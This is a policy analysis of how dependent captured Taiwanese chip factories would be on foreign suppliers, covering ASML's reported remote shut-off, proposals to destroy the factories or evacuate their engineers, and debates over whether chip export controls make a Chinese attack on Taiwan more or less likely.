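If China took Taiwan with its chip factories intact, it would own the buildings and machines but still depend on foreign suppliers to keep them running. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could probably stop most advanced production within a year by withholding parts, chemicals and engineers. This would also cut off most of their own supply of AI chips, and several analysts doubt that they would continue for long.

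### Taking the factories without a battle

An invasion could easily damage the factories. Bloomberg Economics points out that many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centres, and that cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could disrupt the factories' utilities.

China might have a better chance of getting working factories through coercion. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) imagine how it could do this in 2027. Months of Chinese live-fire exercises scare off shipping companies and their insurers, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. China's state chip fund and SMIC then offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at that price. Beijing will protect ships and aircraft travelling to the island if TSMC and Taipei accept, but the exercises may continue if they refuse.

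Collins and Erickson think Beijing is unlikely to force TSMC's shareholders to sell to it, and such a purchase would face legal obstacles. American investors held 41% of TSMC's Taiwan-listed shares when Collins and Erickson wrote, and US authorities could try to cancel sales made under military threat. Owning the shares might not give Beijing control of TSMC's foreign plants either. Wingtech, for example, still owns Nexperia, but officials appointed by a Dutch court run it.

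### What the factories need from abroad

The EUV lithography machines would probably fail first. People familiar with the machines told Bloomberg in 2024 that the equipment quickly stops working without ASML's spare parts, according to the Bangkok Post. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the machines need continuous adjustment, software updates and hands-on servicing. One ASML engineer, for example, caught a fault by feeling a barely noticeable distortion in a cooling hose. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for almost a year before working on a machine alone.

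China would have some of what it needs to maintain ASML's machines. TSMC already does some of the routine maintenance. One of ASML's training centres is in Taiwan, and some of the company's local engineers might stay. ASML also stores spare parts near its customers and says it meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. But those stores would not last long unless ASML kept refilling them, and ASML depends on its own suppliers. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers in EUV machines, trains ASML's staff to do over 95% of the service work on its equipment without help, but the rest could require someone from Germany.

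Production might decline gradually, because engineers could strip broken machines for parts. If 10% of the working EUV machines broke down permanently each month, 53% would still work after six months and 28% after a year. At 20% a month, 7% would still work after a year. The true rate isn't public, and output could fall faster than the number of working machines if defects became more common.

Older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, would last longer than EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says they need specialised maintenance about every six months. Tom's Hardware reports that some spare parts for lithography machines are available on the open market, including on eBay. As the EUV machines failed, TSMC's engineers could use SMIC's method of exposing each fine layer several times with DUV light. The American Enterprise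 Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20% of the chips work.

Most of the specialised materials come from Japan. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are the main suppliers of photoresist for EUV machines, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that applies and develops photoresist. Hoya and AGC make most of the mask blanks, the plates onto which engineers write a chip's pattern. Without new blanks, a factory could keep using its existing masks for a time, but it would still need a steady supply of photoresist. A new supplier's photoresist needs long testing with the machine and every step around it.

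There seems to be no good public estimate of how much photoresist TSMC keeps. Samsung's emergency purchases in 2019 covered six to ten months, so a well-prepared TSMC might last about as long. Stockpiling more couldn't extend this indefinitely, because photoresist deteriorates in storage.

Design software would matter less at first. The factories could go on making existing products, including Nvidia's, because TSMC already has the masks. Chinese designers would need the software to develop new chips for TSMC's processes. They might use unlicensed copies, but they would get no updates or support.

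Energy is the only important import that Beijing could supply. Taiwan depends on imported fuel, so a blockade could shut the factories quickly, but China could send in coal and gas once it controlled the island.

China would also need TSMC's staff to cooperate. Collins and Erickson suggest that employees might refuse to work for a company controlled by Beijing, or quietly sabotage its equipment. It is hard to force people to do difficult work well, and even a small loss of precision or effort could ruin production.

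The times below are rough judgements. They assume that foreign suppliers all stop at once and that China has not built up unusually large stocks.

| Input | Main source | How long advanced production could continue without it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV parts and servicing | Netherlands, United States, Germany | Weeks to months before a steep fall |
| DUV parts and servicing | Netherlands, Japan | Six months or more, with rising defects |
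| EUV photoresist | Japan | Several months, perhaps up to a year |
| Parts for deposition, etching and inspection machines | United States, Japan | Months, depending on the part |
| Design software | United States | Years for existing chips, much less for new designs |
| Fuel | Many countries, or China after a takeover | Weeks in a blockade, but no limit if China supplies it |
| TSMC's own engineers | Taiwan | Days or weeks if many refused to work |

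### Extending the controls to the island

Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the chip industry. Hong Kong is a precedent. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law there, BIS stopped treating the city as a separate destination, so exporters needed the same licences as for the rest of China.

If the United States extended its export controls on China to Taiwan, most of the existing rules would apply to TSMC at once. American companies would need licences to supply any factory there that makes logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would need licences to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Taiwan. The controls also restrict technical help from Americans, and Collins and Erickson say many Taiwanese executives are US citizens.

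The foreign direct product rule would become much less effective at controlling where TSMC's chips went. Once TSMC had lost its American suppliers and customers, it would have no reason to obey BIS about whom it sold to. The controls would therefore have to work by cutting off what the factories need.

The United States could do much of this alone. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* notes that American companies have most of the market for deposition, etching and process-control machines. ASML's light sources come from its Californian subsidiary, Cymer. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that the company could service some restricted machines in China, but not with American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

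Washington would still need Japan to stop supplying photoresist and the Netherlands to stop the rest of ASML's support, preferably on the same day, to prevent the kind of stockpiling that followed the American rules of 2022. Even the 150 days that the MATCH Act would give allies could be enough time for a captured TSMC to stockpile supplies. Beijing could also penalize ASML. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

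TSMC's Arizona plants could also count as part of a Chinese company, because some American rules depend on where a company's parent has its headquarters. Washington would then have to exempt the plants or separate them from Taiwan, and they would lose the support of TSMC's engineers there.

### What China would still gain

A strict cut-off could not take back the chips already on the island. Around a fifth of a year's new AI compute is usually still in production. If the world's stock would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in 2027, that fifth would be about 17 million H100 equivalents. Many of the chips would lack memory or be in plants outside Taiwan. But if China finished even a quarter of them, it would nearly double the roughly 5 million H100 equivalents it has now.

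After that, memory would probably limit China more than processors would. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it can use only Chinese HBM, and expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of HBM. If the captured factories could make processors as good as Nvidia's, the same memory would be enough for about 9 million H100 equivalents, which is less than a tenth of what Nvidia is expected to produce that year with Taiwan's help. Keeping HBM away from the island would matter almost as much as stopping the EUV machines.

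China could also take the machines apart. By May 2024 ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines to customers outside China, and TSMC had bought more than anyone else. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, makes a related argument against the MATCH Act. If ASML had to abandon the roughly 350 immersion machines (the best DUV type) already in China, Chinese toolmakers would be free to service them, copy their parts and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs.

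Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical about copying EUV machines. They think access to a machine would help China understand its components, but would not give it the supply chain behind them or the experience needed to make them work together. A Chinese EUV prototype built partly by copying older machines had not produced any chips when Tom's Hardware wrote about it. The risk of copying would be greater if China controlled Taiwan's factories than if it smuggled in a machine, because it would also have access to people who had run and repaired EUV equipment for years. Even so, China would probably need years to produce copies that worked well enough for a factory, so they would not help much during the first shortage.

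### Can ASML switch the machines off?

ASML may be able to disable EUV machines remotely. In a May 2024 Bloomberg report, also carried by the Taipei Times (2024), two anonymous sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut down TSMC's machines this way. The report also cited anonymous sources as saying the Dutch government had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

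The report describes the shut-off as part of the remote servicing and updating of EUV machines. It doesn't explain whether TSMC's engineers could block the command or reverse it, and it doesn't mention a similar switch for DUV machines. A remote command also needs a working connection. If China cut Taiwan's undersea cables at the start of an attack, as Bloomberg Economics thinks it might, ASML could lose access before anyone decided to shut the machines down.

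TSMC's former chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. Bloomberg took this as a hint about disabling the machines. But Liu could just as well have meant that TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, a point Taiwanese officials have made many times.

If the machines would fail within months anyway, a remote shut-off would mainly stop China from using them to make more chips in the meantime. It would be less useful after a takeover without fighting, because ASML and the Dutch government would be shutting down factories that still supplied Nvidia and Apple.

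### Destroying the factories or evacuating the engineers

Several Americans have proposed destroying the factories. Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* describes a 2021 paper from the US Army War College Press that recommended credibly threatening to do so. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, compared the power China would have over chips after a successful takeover to OPEC's power over oil. He later said that the United States and its allies would never let China take the factories, according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023).

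Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the factories. In May 2023 an American congressman, Seth Moulton, suggested warning China that the United States would "blow up" TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Michele Flournoy, a former US government official, immediately objected. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Taiwan News.

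The previous October, the government had denied a related Bloomberg story, which cited an unnamed American official who said the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Chung reports in *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers* that senior officials denied such a plan existed. Chiu also said that none of the military's war games included evacuating the engineers, according to Taiwan News. These denials are good evidence that Taipei did not want to be associated with such a plan, but they can't show what Washington had prepared on its own.

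Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued that destroying the factories was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without ASML's machines and other foreign inputs. Tom's Hardware makes the same point about American equipment. The argument is strong if the allies are willing to cut off these supplies, but it fails if they aren't, because China could then keep the factories running with imports.

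Yadav and Reason's Bristol AI Safety Centre report on Taiwan's options gives further reasons against demolishing the factories. American advice to destroy them might convince Taiwanese people that the United States did not intend to help. China could use the destruction in its propaganda, and Washington would have one less reason to fight for the island. Taiwan would also lose its most important industry even if it won the war. Others reject the threat of demolition because they doubt that chips have much influence on Beijing's decision whether to invade, an argument the Council on Foreign Relations has published.

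Yadav and Reason consider sabotage more practical. Engineers could contaminate the mirrors in EUV machines or tamper with the masks, while leaving the buildings standing. But if they acted early, they would cripple an industry that Taiwan might still save, and if they waited, Chinese troops might stop them. Engineers could also decide for themselves whether to do this, whatever the government wanted.

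Evacuating TSMC's staff would deprive Beijing of knowledge that is hard to replace, but the company had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, so they suggest moving only the most important people to Japan or South Korea. This would work only if someone had correctly identified them and Taiwan held out long enough for them to leave. SMIC's engineers might replace some of those who left. An evacuation would also reduce Taiwan's chip production during the war, and some of the engineers might never return.

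Unlike sabotage or demolition, evacuating engineers could help expand factories abroad. This may be the best argument for evacuation, because trained people are among the hardest things to replace after losing Taiwan.

### Buying the chips or cutting the factories off

If the factories survived, every government that relied on them would have to choose whether to keep supplying them and buying their chips. Doing so would avoid a severe shortage, but it would reward the takeover and let Beijing decide who got the chips. Cutting the factories off would deny China most of the benefit but leave everyone short of chips.

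Collins and Erickson think it "very plausible" that America's allies, and powerful groups in the United States, would refuse a cut-off. China could encourage them by continuing to sell to American companies and offering better terms to cooperative countries. Collins and Erickson argue that fear of economic harm kept Washington from seriously restricting Russia's oil exports for more than a year, and TSMC matters several times more to the world economy than Russian oil does. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments would sustain them.

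The restrictions on chipmaking machines for China are a partial counterexample, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have kept them for years. But those rules have reduced the three countries' sales without cutting off supplies they needed. If all of Taiwan's main customers cut it off, the world might lose 3% to 5% of GDP in a year.

The choice looks different for AI, where a government may care about its lead over China as well as its own growth. Suppose China took the factories at the start of 2027, when the United States had about 37 million H100 equivalents and China had about 5 million. Without the takeover, the world would have added about 83 million that year, 90% of them from Taiwan.

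If foreign companies kept the factories running and China kept a third of the AI chips they made, China would end the year with about 30 million H100 equivalents. If American buyers got four-fifths of the rest, the United States would have about 83 million. The American lead would fall from about seven to one to less than three to one.

With a complete cut-off, the United States would have only about 44 million. China would have between 6 and 10 million, depending mostly on how many unfinished chips it captured, plus whatever the factories made before they broke down. The American total would be roughly four to seven times China's. Cutting off the factories would protect the American lead much better than buying from them, but American companies would lose nearly half the compute they could otherwise have had.

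That cost depends on how many AI chips other countries can make and package at the time. If the world's stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, the formula for a production halt gives these results:

| Share of new AI compute made outside Taiwan | World AI compute after a year, compared with expectations | Growth lost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 45% | About 10 months |
| 25% | 54% | About 8 months |
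| 50% | 69% | About 5 months |
| 75% | 85% | About 2 months |

The share today is probably 10% or less, because so little advanced packaging takes place outside Taiwan. At that level, the pressure to keep buying would be enormous. A cut-off would be much easier to sustain at 50%, and replacement factories would also be closer to filling the gap. Arizona's new factories will raise the share from 2027 if packaging plants open with them, but it seems unlikely to reach 50% before the 2030s.

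Governments could compromise by continuing to supply the factories that make older chips while withholding HBM and EUV parts. Or they could buy processors from Taiwan and package them elsewhere, so that the HBM never reached the island, though this would need far more foreign packaging capacity than exists. They could also license spare parts one month at a time and stop if China kept too many chips. Each side could then hurt the other quickly, which might preserve some trade but would be very unstable.

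China could also respond to a partial cut-off by withholding older chips, which foreign carmakers depend on. With Taiwan's factories, it would control nearly two-thirds of the world's capacity to make them. Carmakers ran short within weeks when China stopped Nexperia's exports.

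## Do chip controls make a war over Taiwan more or less likely?

Many Taiwanese believe their chip factories help prevent a war. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, describes two forms of this "silicon shield" theory. China may decide not to invade because a war would cut off chips it needs, and the United States may be more willing to defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

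American policy could weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Export controls reduce what China would lose in a war, and TSMC's factories in Arizona will reduce what the United States would lose. The effect on the risk of war depends on how much chips would influence each government's decision, and there is little direct evidence about that.

### The case for letting China use TSMC

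Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, warned in 2020 that cutting Huawei off from TSMC would give China less reason to leave Taiwan alone. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), he proposes that the United States reverse that policy and let Huawei and other Chinese companies make chips at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best processors. The United States would also close the loopholes in its ban on exporting chipmaking equipment.

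The plan needs the equipment ban because, if SMIC could buy better machines, Chinese companies might use TSMC for a few years and then stop needing it. Thompson also wants subsidies for American factories, including Intel's and those that make older chips, because he thinks the United States depends dangerously on Taiwan. He admits that his plan would "unleash" China's AI, and finds some of his ideas distasteful or even dangerous.

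Hsu and Reynolds (2024), in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, had similarly proposed letting China buy American AI chips under monitoring, keeping the equipment in Taiwan and allied countries, and stopping the sales if Beijing crossed agreed red lines. They point out that Washington restricted sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015, and that a year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, which used no American chips.

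Washington has partly followed Thompson's advice by licensing the H200, and Congress may soon tighten the equipment controls. But the November 2026 rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC. By Thompson's reasoning, this combination is dangerous because Chinese companies can't make good chips at home and have less to lose if the factories in Taiwan stop producing.

### What Beijing would gain and lose

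Thompson's argument is easier to assess as a comparison of payoffs. Beijing would gain by attacking if:

political gain + value of denying chips to the United States > value of the chips China would lose + other costs of war

China's political gain from an attack, as counted here, already accounts for the chance that the attack fails. Export controls reduce the value of the chips China would lose by attacking. They also increase what China would gain by denying chips to the United States, because the controls help the United States build AI that China can't match. Giving China access to the chips would have the opposite effects.

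Thompson thinks China has been patient partly because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to develop AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, waiting would become riskier than acting. Stratechery argued in January 2026 that China's best strategy would then be to destroy TSMC's factories, which it could do with missiles, without invading.

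China also has options between waiting and invading:

| Option | What Beijing could gain | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A better chance of taking Taiwan later | A growing American lead in AI |
| Inspect and delay Taiwan's trade | Pressure on Taipei and control over which chips leave | Sanctions and escalation |
| Destroy the factories with missiles | An end to most new AI chips for the United States | War, without gaining the island |
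| Invade | Control of Taiwan, and denial of its chips | War, with the heaviest losses |

The value of the AI chips China would lose probably has little effect on this comparison. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about $54 billion of H200s, around 0.3% of China's annual GDP. Even if the chips were worth five times their price to China, losing them would cost less than 2% of GDP. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost China about 11% of its GDP in the first year. China still receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, most of which the controls don't affect, so it could lose many chips in a war even with the controls in place.

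The argument therefore depends mainly on how much China would gain by denying other countries Taiwan's chips. For this gain to justify a war, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AI will soon decide which country is militarily dominant, that China can't keep up, and that stopping Taiwan's factories would solve the problem.

The last belief is the most doubtful. Even if an attack halted Taiwan's production, the United States would still have the chips already in American data centres and would keep a large lead in AI compute for years. It might reach decisive AI with those chips if it were very close, and it would have time to build factories elsewhere if it were ten years away. An attack would make most sense if decisive AI were a few years off and needed far more compute, but Chinese leaders would struggle to know whether this was the case.

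A partial blockade might suit Beijing better than missiles. *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, a May 2026 interview in *Rest of World*, describes how China's coast guard could inspect every ship leaving the port of Kaohsiung. TSMC could keep making chips, but China would decide which ones left the island. It would have to control flights too, since expensive chips usually travel by air. The silicon shield offers little protection against this, because China could deny chips to the United States without destroying the factories it uses itself.

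### Would Beijing go to war over chips?

The most common reply to Thompson is that China's aims in Taiwan are political. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, notes that China wanted unification long before Taiwan had a chip industry. It predicts that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, considers chips both a weak reason to invade and a weak deterrent.

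If that is right, the controls do little to provoke a war, and Thompson's plan would give China better AI while hardly making Taiwan any safer.

Another reply is that China would lose far more than chips in a war. A Taiwan News article argues that China would lose most of its export revenue and imported supplies, so semiconductors alone are unlikely to change Beijing's decision. These wider losses deter China whether or not Huawei can use TSMC.

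In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) take a position between Thompson and his critics. They agree that politics will matter most to Beijing, but think that fear of falling irreversibly behind in AI could add to the pressure to act. They also expect the United States to remain heavily dependent on Taiwan until at least 2030. An attack before then could do the most damage to American AI, which gives China a reason to act sooner.

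Several political deadlines fall within that period. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals in the armed forces. It isn't clear that he believes human-level AI is close, and China seems to put more emphasis on using AI in areas such as robotics.

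Some evidence suggests that people in China have considered attacking Taiwan for its chips. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist at a prominent state think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*. Her remark shows that the idea was acceptable enough to say in public, but not that Xi shares it. She also proposed taking the factories, which would probably stop working without foreign supplies, whereas Thompson worries that China might destroy them.

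Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the wider question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listing conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applying them to three scenarios. They concluded that such a war was unlikely, and that a country was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. By their account, Thompson's scenario is the less likely of the two. Their conclusion rests on theory and judgement, since no country has been in this position before.

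### What access would do for China's AI

Supporters of the controls argue that weaker Chinese AI makes everyone else safer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". China's military could use such chips to develop autonomous weapons or process intelligence faster. If the controls make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan less likely to succeed, Beijing can expect to gain less from attempting one.

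ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that this benefit depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a shortage of chips could seriously limit how much AI China can use. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own chips.

Short timelines strengthen Thompson's argument too. If AI is about to transform military power, the controls deny China something extremely valuable, but they also give it the strongest reason to attack TSMC. If AI develops slowly, both effects are weaker. People who disagree about the controls may therefore agree about how fast AI is improving but disagree about whether Beijing would start a war if it fell behind.

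Access to TSMC's chips also might not make China dependent again. Chinese companies clearly want them, but their government has been less keen on foreign chips, as its limits on H20 imports showed. The Hoover Institution's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) stresses how determined Xi is to make China a chipmaking superpower. He could let companies use TSMC while still funding Chinese alternatives.

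China could also use a period of open access to advanced chips to prepare for a war. If Chinese companies stockpiled AI processors as they did high-bandwidth memory, losing access to TSMC would hurt them less.

The controls probably give Beijing a little more reason to attack Taiwan's factories. But Thompson's plan to reduce that risk has serious drawbacks, because it would almost certainly improve China's AI and might not make China dependent. The case for it would be much stronger if there were good evidence that Chinese leaders expected American AI to become militarily decisive and saw attacking TSMC as the way to stop it.

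A more limited version might offer some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) concludes that most of what once discouraged China from invading Taiwan has weakened, and that an invasion is likely within ten years. It argues that peace requires both constraints on China and rewards for restraint. Access to some of TSMC's processes, such as those for phone chips, could be one such reward. Washington would have to credibly promise not to withdraw this access while China kept the peace, which would be difficult after so many changes of policy.

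### Would America fight for factories it needed less?

American dependence on Taiwan's chips is a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker reason to fight one, because fighting could destroy the factories and a blockade could stop their exports before American forces arrived. If Beijing took the island and offered to keep selling chips, some American companies might prefer that to a long war.

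Polls suggest that chips make the American public more sympathetic to Taiwan. In a June 2025 survey by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, which the Taipei Times reported, 70% of respondents supported military action if China invaded or blockaded the island. Taiwan's role in making semiconductors was among the top reasons for defending it, and 71% said it made them more likely to support a commitment. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in China Crisis* (2025) found that the public opposed sending American troops. The two results are compatible if many people who support "military action" are thinking of weapons or naval help.

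The US commitment to Taiwan can also change much faster than US dependence on its chips. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) compares two appearances by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, at an annual conference in Singapore. In 2025 he said that if deterrence failed, the United States would "fight and win". In 2026, shortly after Xi had warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, Hegseth did not mention the island, although the United States needed its chips about as much as it had a year earlier.

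Moving chip production to Arizona could strengthen or weaken America's commitment to Taiwan. The Stimson Center argues that joint investment in AI will tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's, because the two countries' companies will depend on each other's success, although American pressure to move production has made Taiwanese people doubt that their chip industry protects them.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, warn that if the United States made enough chips at home to withstand a war, it would be less willing to defend Taiwan. They are concerned about an attempt to bring the whole supply chain to America, but see a TSMC factory in Arizona as a sensible hedge. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) expects the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry to last for the rest of the decade, but to weaken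 later if the United States closes the technological gap with Taiwan.

Some analysts do not want a stronger American commitment to Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investment could help draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and says that chip factories can't justify intervention. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* notes that defending Taiwan has become far more costly and risky since 1979, when American military superiority in the strait seemed assured. As this continues, chips have to matter more to the United States for its commitment to stay as strong as it was.

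Moving chip production to the United States also reduces what China could gain by denying chips to the Americans, because a halt in Taiwan would delay American AI by less. Taiwan might then be a less attractive target, but the United States would also have less reason to protect it. American support could weaken before Taiwan became a less attractive target, because Washington might feel safer as soon as it had enough chips for its armed forces and most important companies, long before factories in Arizona could replace those in Taiwan.

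### What earlier wars can tell us

The traditional argument is that trade prevents war because countries that trade more have more to lose. Pham and Scholten point to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a problem for this view. Russia traded extensively with Europe in 2022 but invaded anyway and redirected its energy exports.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If a country depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them, it may decide to fight before it becomes weaker. Japan in 1941 is the classic example. The United States cut off oil exports to Japan that summer, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began seizing South-East Asia, including the oil fields of what is now Indonesia.

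Thompson's warning about chip controls resembles this theory, but the comparison with Japan is imperfect. Japan was already fighting a war in China and needed oil to continue it. It could also use the oil fields it captured, while China could not run TSMC's factories for long without foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten think this difference makes chips much better than oil at preventing war. They say TSMC's factories would give China a reason to invade if the company could make advanced chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs.

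*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) examines how trade affects whether international crises escalate. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method of recording which conditions were present in each case and looking for combinations that tend to accompany an outcome. The paper concludes that trade in goods with complex international supply chains generally makes conflict less likely to escalate, and that moving production home can have the opposite effect.

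This is useful evidence that the kind of trade matters, but it can't show how much chip controls change the risk of war over Taiwan. Countries may build complex supply chains with each other because they already expect peace. A study of crises also misses cases in which trade prevented a crisis from starting. And no past crisis involved a product whose supply was as concentrated as that of advanced chips, or a technology that leaders thought might soon decide the balance of power.

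Pham and Scholten oppose broad controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment because they want China to remain dependent on suppliers such as ASML. Thompson would withhold the equipment to make China depend on TSMC. All three agree that dependence discourages war, but they disagree about whether an equipment ban increases dependence or just makes China develop its own equipment sooner. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their advice assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who thinks the next few years are the most dangerous might reasonably prefer the controls.

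The closest precedent for the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese chips may be "King Cotton", which appears in the title of Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026). When the American Civil War began in 1861, Confederate leaders believed that Britain would have to support them because its mills depended on their cotton, and they held back exports to increase the pressure. Britain had large stocks, bought more from India and Egypt, and stayed neutral, although many of its mill workers lost their jobs. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than cotton, but the case shows that a government can accept serious economic harm to stay out of a war.

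China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the United States introduced its broad chip controls, but this is very weak evidence about their effect on the risk of war. If the controls had doubled the annual risk from 1% to 2%, there would still have been a 92% chance of four peaceful years.
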